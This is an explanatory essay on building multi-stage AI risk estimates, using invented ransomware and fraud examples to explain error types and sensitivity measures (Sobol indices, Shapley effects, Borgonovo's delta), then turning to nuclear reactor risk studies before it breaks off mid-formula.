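# Attributing Error Across the Stages of a Multi-Step AI Risk Estimate

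## How an AI risk estimate is built from stages, and the kinds of error in it

An AI risk estimate is a figure for the harm that an AI system may cause or help people to cause, such as the probability of a catastrophe by some date or an expected loss in dollars per year. Records of past incidents are too limited to provide such a figure directly, so estimators build it from smaller judgements. They test what the system can do, judge how much that would help an attacker, and then estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do. Each step is a stage, which supplies one number or one conditional probability. The stages and the rule for combining them make up a risk model. Any stage can be wrong, and because the rule usually multiplies the stages, an error in one changes the final figure by the same factor.

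In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a new AI system a set of hacking exercises, and the system solves 60% of them. The developer wants to know what this result means for the risk of ransomware attacks on hospitals (ransomware is software that keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays).

| Stage | Without AI | With AI | 90% interval, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the hacking test | none | 60% | 52% to 68% |
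| Criminal groups that attack hospitals | 20 | 20 | 10 to 35 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 10 to 21 |
| Chance that an attempt gets into the network | 5% | 10% | 7% to 14% |
| Chance of encrypting the files, once inside | 50% | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| Average loss per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million | $0.25 million to $6 million |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$10 million** | **$30 million** | **$3 million to $100 million** |

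The test score never enters the multiplication. Experts look at it and judge the uplift, meaning the increase in what a person or group can achieve because they have access to an AI system. Here they think that AI raises the number of attempts by half and doubles the chance of getting in. The column without AI is the baseline, and the difference between the two bottom lines, $20 million a year, is the harm that the estimate attributes to AI. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The one in the last row comes from a Monte Carlo simulation: a computer draws a value for each stage at random from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. (The ranges here are lognormal, which means skewed towards high values, and the draws are independent.)

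The developer could have stopped at the test score. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, company safety frameworks largely do this, setting thresholds for what a system can do and attaching safeguards to each threshold without measuring the risk itself. But if only two groups attacked hospitals instead of twenty, the score would still be 60%, while the expected loss would be a tenth as large. A companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, and likelihood and harm as the outputs a decision-maker needs. Only an estimate of likelihood and harm can be compared with a limit such as the one in American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and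 landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

### Why the stages multiply

Twenty groups making 15 attempts each produce 300 attempts a year. One in ten gets in, which leaves 30 break-ins. Half of those end with encrypted files, which leaves 15 successful attacks at $2 million each. Every stage takes its fraction of whatever came through the stage before, and taking a fraction of a fraction is multiplication. For a chain of events A₁ to Aₙ the general rule is

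P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

where P(A₂ | A₁) is a conditional probability: the probability of A₂ in those cases where A₁ has happened.

Dropping the condition that the earlier steps succeeded gives a wrong answer. Suppose that half of the attempts come from skilled groups, which get in 18% of the time and encrypt the files in 54% of those cases, and half come from clumsy groups, whose figures are 2% and 14%. The average chance of getting in is 10%. An expert who pictures the average group will put the chance of encryption at 34%, and the product is 3.4%. The actual success rate is 5%, because nine in ten intruders belong to skilled groups, so the chance of encryption among intruders is 50%. Murray and colleagues therefore make each step's probability conditional on the success of the earlier ones. They also cite a much coarser chain from *Adapting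 Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), which multiplies the probability that a capability exists by the probability of misuse given that it exists and the probability of harm given misuse.

Multiplying the chances of success works for steps that must all succeed. When an attacker has several independent routes to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is one minus the product of each route's chance of failure. For example, if a deceptive email gets an attacker in 6% of the time and unpatched software 4% of the time, and the two are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.94 × 0.96, or 9.8%.

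### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

The table covers one scenario and ends in one number. The definition of risk that AI risk modellers have borrowed from engineering is wider. According to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. One answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

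R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick preferred "probability and consequence" to the common formula "probability times consequence" because very different risks can have the same expected loss. In the hospital example, fifteen attacks of $2 million give an expected loss of $30 million a year. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $30 billion disaster has the same expected loss, but nobody would prepare for it in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick treated risk as the whole curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Expected loss is the average that this curve implies. It is still a convenient summary, and several of the published AI estimates use it.

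The set also has to include every scenario that matters, and no list can guarantee that. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category, "other", for the scenarios nobody has thought of. The analyst gives it a probability like any other entry, based on the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. Leaving this category out would implicitly set that probability to zero. A shorter record is weaker evidence that the probability is low, and for recent AI systems the record is very short.

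### Kinds of error

The simplest kind is parameter error, which is a wrong value for a stage that belongs in the model. If the estimate assumes that criminal groups make 15 attempts a year and they actually make 40, the expected loss should have been $80 million. More data on the same quantity will usually reduce this error.

Extrapolation error is the gap between what a test or trial measured and the quantity the model needs. The hacking exercises in the example have no security staff watching the network, so a score of 60% may overstate the system's ability. Tests can also understate ability. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that benchmarks and other tests set only a lower bound on what a system can do, since testers often fail to draw out its full ability, a problem called under-elicitation. Nuclear engineers have a similar difficulty when they must infer how equipment will behave in an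 accident from data collected under other conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), classes this as "model uncertainty". (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the likelihood and size of accidents from chains of component events.) Extrapolation error deserves a separate name in AI risk estimates because so many of them begin with a test.

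A risk estimate has structural error when it uses the wrong stages, omits a pathway, or combines the stages by the wrong rule. The hospital model omits criminals who skip the encryption and instead copy the patient records and threaten to publish them. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Refining the numbers already in the model would not have corrected this error.

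Ord and colleagues also show what structural error does to very small probabilities. A calculated probability of catastrophe X holds only if the argument behind it, A, is sound, so the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. A flaw is more likely when the argument has many steps. One safety argument for a particle collider needed around 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, far above the argument's upper limit on the risk, which was two in a billion per year. Allowing for a flawed argument matters much less when the harm is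 as ordinary as ransomware.

Two stages are dependent when a high value or an error in one makes the same more likely in the other. For example, more criminals will presumably attack hospitals if attacks become easier. Suppose there are equally likely to be 10 groups, each with a 5% chance of getting in, or 30 groups, each with a 15% chance. The averages are still 20 groups and 10%, but the expected loss is now $37.5 million, a quarter more than multiplying the averages would give. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this link, between the number of actors and the chance of success, to keep the computation manageable.

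Measurement errors can also be linked across stages. Under-elicitation lowers the estimate for every stage that relies on the same test, and Murray and colleagues expect that it would outweigh any other parameter if a risk model included it explicitly. The nuclear manual covers a related case. When an analyst uses the same data for two or more stages, the simulation must sample the values for those stages together.

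### Scatter, bias and chance

Random scatter shrinks as observations accumulate, but systematic bias does not. With 100 hacking exercises, a score of 60% has a margin of about 8 percentage points either way. With 10,000, the margin is under one point. But if poor instructions from the testers lowered the AI system's score by 20 points, the score will still be about 20 points too low after 10,000 exercises, despite the small margin.

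The difference between random and systematic error grows when stages are multiplied together. If five stages are each off by a factor of 1.25 in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. If all five err in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of about 3. Asking more experts helps reduce random error but may not reduce systematic error at all, since experts who have read the same incident reports can share a mistake.

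Estimates are also uncertain because of both chance in the world and lack of knowledge, which engineers call aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Even someone who knew every rate in the table exactly could not say how many attacks will succeed next year. With an average of 15, the count would fall between 9 and 21 in about nine years out of ten, purely by chance. The interval of 7% to 14% for getting in is epistemic, because there is a true rate that the experts do not know. Research can narrow that interval but cannot remove the chance variation in the yearly count. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished the two by calling the rate in the world a "frequency" and the state of knowledge about it a "probability", so a full answer is a probability curve over possible frequencies.

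A published range may cover only one kind of uncertainty. The intervals that Murray and colleagues collect from experts reflect uncertainty about an average and leave out the variation from one attack to the next. Murray and colleagues warn that this probably understates the total risk when a few losses are vastly larger than the rest.

### Three questions about one estimate

Someone who asks which stage "drives" the hospital estimate could mean any of three things, and the answers differ.

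A defender deciding what to protect may want to know which stage causes the increase in risk. We can find out by returning the stages to their baseline values one at a time. With the chance of getting in back at 5%, the expected loss falls from $30 million to $15 million. With attempts back at 10 per group, it falls from $30 million to $20 million, so easier entry is the larger cause. The two reductions add up to $25 million, more than the whole increase of $20 million, because the stages multiply and part of the increase occurs only when both change.

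They may instead want to know which stage causes the width of the final range. If the experts learned that the average loss per attack was exactly $2 million, the range for the yearly total would shrink from $3–100 million to about $12–60 million. Learning the exact chance of getting in would leave the range almost unchanged. Most of the width therefore comes from uncertainty about the average loss, which AI does not affect in this example. A stage's uncertainty share is the fraction of the spread that comes from that stage, and there are exact formulas for it. Researchers can use it to choose what to study next.

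Or they may want to know which stage was actually wrong. Suppose hospitals have quietly installed better backups and monitoring, and intruders now manage to encrypt the files only 10% of the time. The experts had estimated 50%, with the narrowest range in the model relative to its size, and this stage's uncertainty share is close to zero even though its estimate is wrong. No one could have found this error from the table. Analysts can answer the first two questions by calculation from the risk model alone, but the third needs evidence from outside the model, such as data from hospitals.

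It also needs evidence about individual steps. With the true figure of 10%, the expected loss is $6 million, which lies inside the range of $3–100 million, so a year's total losses would probably not reveal the error. Separate counts of break-ins and of encryptions would reveal it at once. To get this more specific evidence, Murray and colleagues propose to register predictions before trials of AI assistance, and to compare their models with what security firms observe at individual steps of real attacks. They note that AI capabilities and criminal activity are both changing all the time, which makes it hard to trace a change in criminal activity to a particular level of AI capability.

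Expert review is the usual substitute. To test theirs, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert with a warning that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three. For one step, they had changed 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. This is decent evidence that a forewarned reviewer can notice large errors, although it comes from one person and three numbers. It is weaker evidence that the original values were right, since the reviewer and the team could share misconceptions, and the team had noted that the source material for all three original values was weak.

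## How to divide the uncertainty of a result among its stages

When the stages of an estimate multiply, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, whose uncertainty is easy to divide among its parts. An invented example estimates what a type of online fraud costs each year, now that criminals use AI to write the messages. It multiplies four independent factors. Each is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal distribution.

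| Factor | 90% interval | Ratio of top to bottom | Log standard deviation | Log variance | Uncertainty share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 5,000 to 20,000 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 17% |
| Average amount stolen per success | $1,000 to $100,000 | 100 | 1.40 | 1.96 | 70% |
| Total cost to society per dollar stolen | $1.50 to $6 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 6% |
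| **Cost per year** | **$60,000 to $15 million** | **about 250** | **1.67** | **2.80** | **100%** |

Rounding explains the small mismatches in the sums. The median of a lognormal factor is the geometric mean of the endpoints of its interval. The median amount stolen is therefore $10,000, which is ten times the bottom of its interval and a tenth of the top. Multiplying the four medians gives the median yearly cost, $950,000.

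A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. If a factor's interval spans a ratio R, its log standard deviation is

σ = ln(R) / 3.29

For the chance of success this is 2.303 / 3.29, or 0.70. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and when independent quantities add, so do their variances. The log variances of the four factors sum to 2.80, and each factor's uncertainty share is its own log variance divided by that sum:

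shareᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²)

The total also gives the width of the result. The result's log standard deviation is the square root of 2.80, or 1.67, so its width is exp(3.29 × 1.67), a factor of about 250.

Multiplying the four low ends together, and then the four high ends, gives a range of $7,500 to $120 million, a ratio of 16,000. That range is far too wide for a 90% interval, because it would contain the true cost about 99.6% of the time. Each factor has a 5% chance of exceeding its high end, so the chance that all four do is about one in 160,000. Usually a high value of one factor is combined with a middling or low value of another, and they partly cancel.

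Because the rule squares the log standard deviations, stages with wide intervals account for most of the uncertainty. On the log scale, the interval for the amount stolen is twice as wide as the interval for the chance of success (two powers of ten against one), so its share is four times as large. If researchers learned the exact average amount stolen, the ratio for the yearly cost would fall from 250 to about 21. If they learned the number of attempts and the cost per dollar stolen, it would fall only to about 170. In the hospital example, the average loss per attack had a 90% interval with a ratio of 24, and its share of the uncertainty was 79%, against 4% for the chance of getting into the network.

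These wide ranges also pull the mean away from the median. For a lognormal result,

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

where σ² is the total log variance. The mean yearly cost is therefore about 4.1 times the median, or $3.9 million, and there is an 80% chance that the true figure is lower than that. A few very high possibilities raise the mean and have no effect on the median. An estimate that reports an expected loss depends heavily on the width of its widest stage, even if everyone agrees about that stage's median.

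### When two factors move together

Suppose now that the chance of success and the amount stolen have a correlation of 0.5 on the log scale. This could happen because both estimates depend on how convincing the AI-written messages are, and nobody knows that exactly. The variance of the sum gains an extra term:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄² + 2ρσ₂σ₃

With ρ = 0.5 the extra term is 0.98, which brings the total to 3.78. The 90% interval for the yearly cost becomes $39,000 to $23 million, and the ratio of its upper end to its lower end grows from about 250 to about 600. The median stays at $950,000, but the mean rises from $3.9 million to $6.3 million, because the largest thefts now tend to coincide with the highest success rates.

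A negative correlation does the opposite. Perhaps criminals who go after large sums meet more careful victims. With ρ = −0.5 the ratio would be about 85. So the same four ranges are compatible with a final ratio of 85 or of 600, and nothing in the ranges themselves indicates which is right. According to Touzet and colleagues, published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. The tools they recommend are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which quantities influence which, and copulas, which are functions that join separate distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen dependence. (Nuclear engineers treat a related problem, in which one event disables several components, as common-cause failure.)

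### Changing one input at a time

The neat formula for shares needs a pure product with lognormal, independent factors. Analysts have several methods for other models, and the simplest is to hold every factor at its median and move one of them from the bottom of its range to the top. In the fraud example, the yearly cost then runs:

- from $0.47 million to $1.9 million as the number of attempts varies, and the same for the cost per dollar stolen
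- from $0.3 million to $3 million as the chance of success varies
- from $0.095 million to $9.5 million as the amount stolen varies.

A tornado plot shows these swings as a stack of horizontal bars, with the widest at the top. An even more local method uses only the derivative, ∂Y/∂Xᵢ, which is the rate at which the result Y changes for a very small change in the factor Xᵢ. In a product, a 1% rise in any factor raises the result by 1%, so in percentage terms the derivative ranks all four factors equally, regardless of how uncertain each one is.

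Moving one factor at a time accounts for each factor's range, but it never combines two unusual values. Varying the number of attempts across its range changes the cost by $1.4 million if the average theft is $10,000, but by $14 million if the average theft is $100,000. The highest cost in the tornado plot is $9.5 million, and there is about an 8% chance of exceeding it.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show how little of the range of possible inputs is covered by varying one factor at a time. If the possible values of three factors form a cube, moving one factor at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. Every point visited lies within the sphere that just touches the faces, which fills about half of the cube. The equivalent share is 31% with four factors and 0.25% with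 ten. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that around a third relied on one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, although most of the papers had clearly nonlinear models. Papers in medicine and economics often used a proper Monte Carlo simulation for the overall range but a tornado plot for the individual factors.

The objection is much weaker for a pure chain of multiplications than the paper's title suggests. Saltelli and colleagues accept that the method is adequate for linear models, and a product becomes linear on the log scale because its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If we measure the swings in the fraud example on the log scale, square them and divide each square by the sum of the squares, we get exactly the shares in the first table. This shortcut doesn't work when a model adds several pathways together or when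 factors depend on each other.

### Sobol indices

A more general approach is to let all the factors vary at once and ask how much of the variance in the result would disappear if one of them became known. This is the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result for a given value of factor i, taken over all the other factors. If that average moves a lot as Xᵢ changes, the factor explains a lot of the variance. The idea is old in risk analysis. Iman and Hora (1990), in *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance*, discussed the expected reduction in variance as a measure for fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how component failures lead to an accident.

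The total Sobol index starts from the other end. It is the fraction of the variance that would be left, on average, if every factor except i were known:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ means all the factors other than i. The difference between the two indices comes from interactions. With independent factors, as Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, set out, the variance splits into a part for each factor alone, a part for each pair, a part for each group of three, and so on. The first-order index counts only the part that belongs to the factor alone. The total index also counts every interaction that involves the factor.

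On the log scale, the fraud example has no interactions, because doubling the number of attempts adds the same amount to the logarithm of the cost whatever the other factors are. Both indices are then equal to the shares of 6%, 17%, 70% and 6%. In dollars, the effect of doubling the attempts depends on how often they succeed and how much they take. Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola (2012), in *Moment Independent Importance Measures*, derive the first-order index for a product of independent lognormal factors, which simplifies to

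Sᵢ = (exp(σᵢ²) − 1) / (exp(σ²) − 1)

A similar calculation gives the total index:

Tᵢ = (1 − exp(−σᵢ²)) / (1 − exp(−σ²))

In dollars, the amount stolen has a first-order index of 39% and a total index of 91%, while the number of attempts has a first-order index of 1% and a total index of 17%. Neither type of index divides the variance into shares that add up to 100%. The four first-order indices sum to 46% because they exclude interactions, which account for more than half of the variance in dollars. The four total indices sum to 167% because each interaction is counted once for every factor involved.

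They are still useful for different decisions. A research team that can investigate only one factor would choose the one with the highest first-order index. A modeller who wants to simplify the model needs the total index, because a factor can have a first-order index of zero and still matter. Borgonovo and colleagues discuss a standard test case, the Ishigami function:

y = sin(x₁) + 7 sin²(x₂) + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin(x₁)

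where each input is equally likely to be anywhere between −π and π. The sine of x₁ averages to zero, so learning x₃ never changes the expected value of y, and the first-order index of x₃ is zero. But a large x₃ spreads y out much more than a small one does. The total index of x₃ is positive, so a modeller who looked at it would not fix x₃ at an arbitrary value.

### Shapley effects

*Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum) points out that neither Sobol index reliably sums to 100%. The statistician Art Owen therefore proposed a measure that does. It uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a team's earnings among its members. Here, the members are the factors and the earnings are the variance they explain.

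Imagine learning the factors one after another, and recording how much of the variance each one removes when its turn comes. The Shapley effect of a factor is the average of that amount over every possible order. In symbols, with d factors,

Shᵢ = (1/d) Σ [V(u ∪ {i}) − V(u)] / C(d − 1, |u|)

The sum runs over every set u of factors that leaves out i, including the empty set. V(u) is the fraction of the variance explained by knowing all the factors in u, |u| is the number of factors in u, and C(d − 1, |u|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out i.

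According to Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must sum to the total. Two factors that contribute equally to every set must get equal shares, and a factor that contributes nothing to any set must get nothing. Finally, the shares for the sum of two games must be the sums of the shares for each. When the factors are independent, the rule splits each interaction equally among the factors involved, and the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total Sobol indices. The Shapley effects for the fraud example in dollars are 8%, 21%, 63% and 8%. (The same formula can divide other totals, such as the uplift from an AI system.)

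The main reason to use Shapley effects is dependence. Take the log scale again, with the correlation of 0.5 between the chance of success and the amount stolen. The formulas that Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive for correlated normal inputs give these results:

| Factor | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
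| Attempts per year | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 52% | 10% | 31% |
| Average amount stolen per success | 81% | 39% | 60% |
| Total cost per dollar stolen | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The total indices are now smaller than the first-order ones for both correlated factors, which could not happen with independent factors. Learning the chance of success also gives information about the amount stolen, so it reduces the variance by 52%. If the amount stolen and everything else are already known, it removes only 10%. The chance of success therefore removes 52% in the half of the possible orders where it comes before the amount stolen and 10% in the half where it comes after, for an average of 31%. This is nearly twice its 17% share in the independent case, even though its own range has not changed.

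When inputs are dependent, a Sobol index is no longer the percentage of the variance that belongs to one input. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) makes the same point and notes that Shapley effects are still easy to read as percentages, since they are never negative and sum to one. Some earlier extensions of the variance decomposition to dependent inputs could give an input negative importance, which would rank it below an input with no influence.

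Oddly, a quantity that does not appear in the formula can have a positive Shapley effect if it is correlated with one that does. Iooss and Prieur show that if the result is Y = X₁, and X₂ has the same distribution as X₁ and a correlation of ρ with it, then X₂ has a Shapley effect of ρ²/2 in the normal case. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 12.5%. The score on the hacking test in the hospital example is such a quantity. If an analyst listed it as an extra input, correlated with the chance of getting in, it would have a positive Shapley effect, and the chance of getting in would have a smaller one than before.

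The 2022 paper *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* treats this as a defect and proposes a different allocation rule that gives such outside quantities a share of zero. Whether it is a defect depends on the purpose. Someone deciding what to measure may find it useful to know that a cheap test would reduce the uncertainty. Someone who wants to know where in the model the uncertainty enters should leave the test score off the list or use the newer rule.

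Owen and Prieur show that two inputs which determine each other exactly always receive equal Shapley effects. If the chance of success and the amount stolen had a correlation of 1 on the log scale, each would have a share of 46%, even though one ranges over a factor of 10 and the other over a factor of 100. Equal shares make sense because learning either value would reveal the other, but they would be misleading about which estimate is less precise.

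### Borgonovo's delta

All of these indices measure uncertainty by variance, but the variance of a result in dollars can rise when researchers learn more. The standard deviation of the yearly fraud cost is about $15.2 million. If researchers learned that the average theft, one of the four factors, was exactly $100,000, the standard deviation would rise to $16.7 million. Yet the 90% interval would run from $2.1 million to $43 million, so its upper end would be 21 times its lower end instead of 250 times. Borgonovo and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that variance is a poor summary of uncertainty when the distribution is skewed.

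The alternative that Emanuele Borgonovo introduced in 2007 compares whole distributions. Let f(y) be the probability density of the result, and f(y | xᵢ) its density once factor i is known to have the value xᵢ. Borgonovo's delta is

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | xᵢ)| dy ]

The integral is the area between the two curves. Half of that area is the probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and delta is the average of this amount over the possible values of xᵢ. Delta is 0 if learning the factor would never change the distribution, and it can be at most 1. It also works when the factors are dependent, but the deltas of the factors do not generally sum to 1, so they are not shares of the uncertainty.

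The independent fraud example now has five sets of answers:

| Factor | Share on log scale | First-order index, dollars | Total index, dollars | Shapley effect, dollars | Delta, either scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 6% | 1% | 17% | 8% | 0.08 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 17% | 4% | 41% | 21% | 0.15 |
| Average amount stolen per success | 70% | 39% | 91% | 63% | 0.42 |
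| Total cost per dollar stolen | 6% | 1% | 17% | 8% | 0.08 |

Delta is the same on both scales because taking logarithms stretches the two curves in the same way and leaves the area between them unchanged. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) shows that a wider family of measures based on densities stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of scale. Sobol indices generally stay the same only under a change of units or a shift of the zero point. Converting dollars to euros doesn't change them, but taking the logarithm of the dollar amounts can.

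In this example delta ranks the factors in the same order as the other measures, because in a chain of independent lognormal factors each delta depends only on the factor's log-variance share. Delta can give a different order for models with other shapes. Francom and Nachtsheim compared the methods on a ten-parameter model of how strongly a metal resists deformation. The Sobol and Shapley measures ranked parameter 3 second in importance, while delta ranked parameter 7 second.

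### Dollars or powers of ten

The choice of scale can matter more than the choice of index. Borgonovo and colleagues give the example of five identical lognormal factors, each with a log standard deviation of 1. Each factor accounts for a fifth of the variance on the log scale, but learning one of them would reduce the variance on the raw scale by only about 1%, so a decision-maker could conclude that it is hardly worth knowing. The raw variance comes mostly from rare cases in which several factors are high together, and knowing one factor does little to show whether the others are high too.

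The two scales agree on the ranking of independent lognormal factors, but they may disagree for other distributions. Suppose we add a fifth factor to the fraud example, a safeguard that banks are about to introduce, with a 10% chance of cutting the losses by a factor of 1,000 and a 90% chance of doing nothing. On the log scale this factor accounts for about 60% of the variance, more than any other, because the difference between a thousandfold reduction and no reduction is large in logarithms. In dollars its first-order index is 0.6%, the lowest of the five. The safeguard reduces the expected loss by only 10%, and the worst outcomes remain almost as likely as before. The safeguard's delta is 0.17 on either scale, well below the amount stolen, which has a delta of about 0.4.

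The log scale suits someone who wants to know a risk's order of magnitude, while dollars (or deaths) suit someone whose decision depends on the expected loss or on the worst cases. The log scale also cannot represent a result of exactly zero, which matters if a pathway to harm might be impossible.

Logarithms are still tempting in practice because a handful of enormous values determine the variance of very skewed results, so simulations converge slowly. *Transformations and Invariance in the Sensitivity Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Borgonovo, 2014) reports that transforming the output can produce stable estimates where none were possible before, but that the resulting indices may mislead unless the transformation leaves the measure unchanged. A published chart of uncertainty shares should therefore state its scale. Otherwise, a reader who sees that a stage accounts for "70% of the uncertainty"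 cannot tell whether that means 70% of the variance in dollars or in the logarithm of dollars.

### Stated ranges and true ones

Every method so far takes the stated ranges and the structure of the model as given. Suppose the experts in the fraud example are overconfident about the amount stolen, and give a 90% interval of $3,200 to $32,000 when their knowledge only justifies $1,000 to $100,000. Its ratio falls from 100 to 10, and the shares become 13%, 37%, 37% and 13%, so the amount stolen now seems no more important than the chance of success. The ratio for the yearly cost falls from 250 to 45, and its supposed 90% interval would contain the true cost only about 74% of the time.

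Overconfidence thus makes the final range too narrow and also directs attention away from the stage that caused the problem. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty, so that developers can aim further evaluations at them. This is sensible if the ranges are honest. If they are not, the evaluations may go to the stages whose experts were most candid about how little they knew. (Even with honest ranges, a large share does not establish that further research would change any decision.)

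The formula for log-variance shares does not use the medians, so the encryption stage in the hospital example could have a badly wrong median and still have a share close to zero.

The structure of the model also affects the shares. A pathway that the modellers left out, such as fraud by telephone, has no range and so gets no share. If they assume that the chance of success and the amount stolen are independent when their correlation is actually 0.5, the chance of success gets a share of 17% on the log scale, whereas its Shapley effect with that correlation would be 31%.

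Modellers may also have a motive to choose narrow ranges. Saltelli and colleagues note that an honest analysis can produce an inconveniently wide result, which may lead modellers to "massage" the input uncertainty until the output looks more acceptable. They recommend that anyone auditing a model used for policy check whether the modellers inflated or deflated the input ranges. *On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering* (Cousin, Janon and colleagues, 2019) studies mathematically how the choice of input distributions influences Sobol indices, and supports using them as one indicator among others.

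A simple way to check the effect of overconfidence is to widen each range in turn and recalculate the shares. If the interval for the chance of success should have had a ratio of 100 instead of 10, its share would rise from 17% to 46%, level with the amount stolen. If the interval for the number of attempts should have had a ratio of 16 instead of 4, its share would rise from 6% to 21%, still well below the amount stolen. The ranking in this example is therefore much more sensitive to overconfidence about the chance of success than about the number of attempts. It is harder to say how much to widen a range. The best evidence would be a record of how often the true values fell inside earlier ranges from the same kind of experts.

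## Nuclear reactor risk studies: where their errors turned out to lie

Nuclear engineers have estimated the risk of reactor accidents stage by stage since the early 1970s, so people have had half a century to find their mistakes. They developed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) because there were too few accidents to estimate the risk by counting them. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission could rely only on a poll of experts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission put the chance of a disastrous release at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) and admitted that nobody knew the real figure. PRA replaced that single guess with many separate estimates about pumps, valves and operators, for which some data existed.

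### One accident sequence

Reactor risk studies rely mainly on two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward at each safety system, according to whether the system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Analysts use the event tree to lay out the stages of the estimate and fault trees to calculate each stage's probability.

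At a hypothetical reactor, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency cooling then either starts or fails. If it fails, the fuel melts, and the containment building around the reactor ruptures early one time in ten and otherwise holds for a while.

Nobody has data on how often the whole emergency cooling system fails, so the analysts draw a fault tree. The system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one valve that all the water must pass through. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the valve sticks. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the valve 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are independent,

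P(cooling fails) ≈ 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

The chance that this leak melts the core is then 0.001 × 0.0002, or 2 in 10 million per reactor-year. The chance of a melt with an early rupture is a tenth of that. A full study adds up the chances of many such sequences, but a real reactor has perhaps billions, so the analysts must also decide which to leave out.

### Failures with a shared cause

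Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both pumps at once, such as a flood in the pump room or a mechanic who adjusts both of them wrongly. Then

P(both pumps fail) = 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

The chance that the pumps fail together is about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000, although each pump is as reliable as before. The chance of a core melt from the leak rises from 2 in 10 million to about 12 in 10 million.

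Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the fraction of failures that are shared is the beta factor. Adding a third pump would barely help. If the pumps were independent, it would cut the chance of losing them all to 1 in a million, but if the shared cause stops all three, the chance stays at about 1 in 1,000. The result also depends heavily on the beta factor. With two pumps, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 5,000 if the beta factor is 1% and about 1 in 500 if it is 20%.

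Engineers rank the parts of a fault tree with two measures. The Fussell-Vesely importance of an event is the fraction of the risk that involves it, which is the fraction that would disappear if the event never happened. Its risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the event were certain. If R is the total risk and pᵢ the probability of event i,

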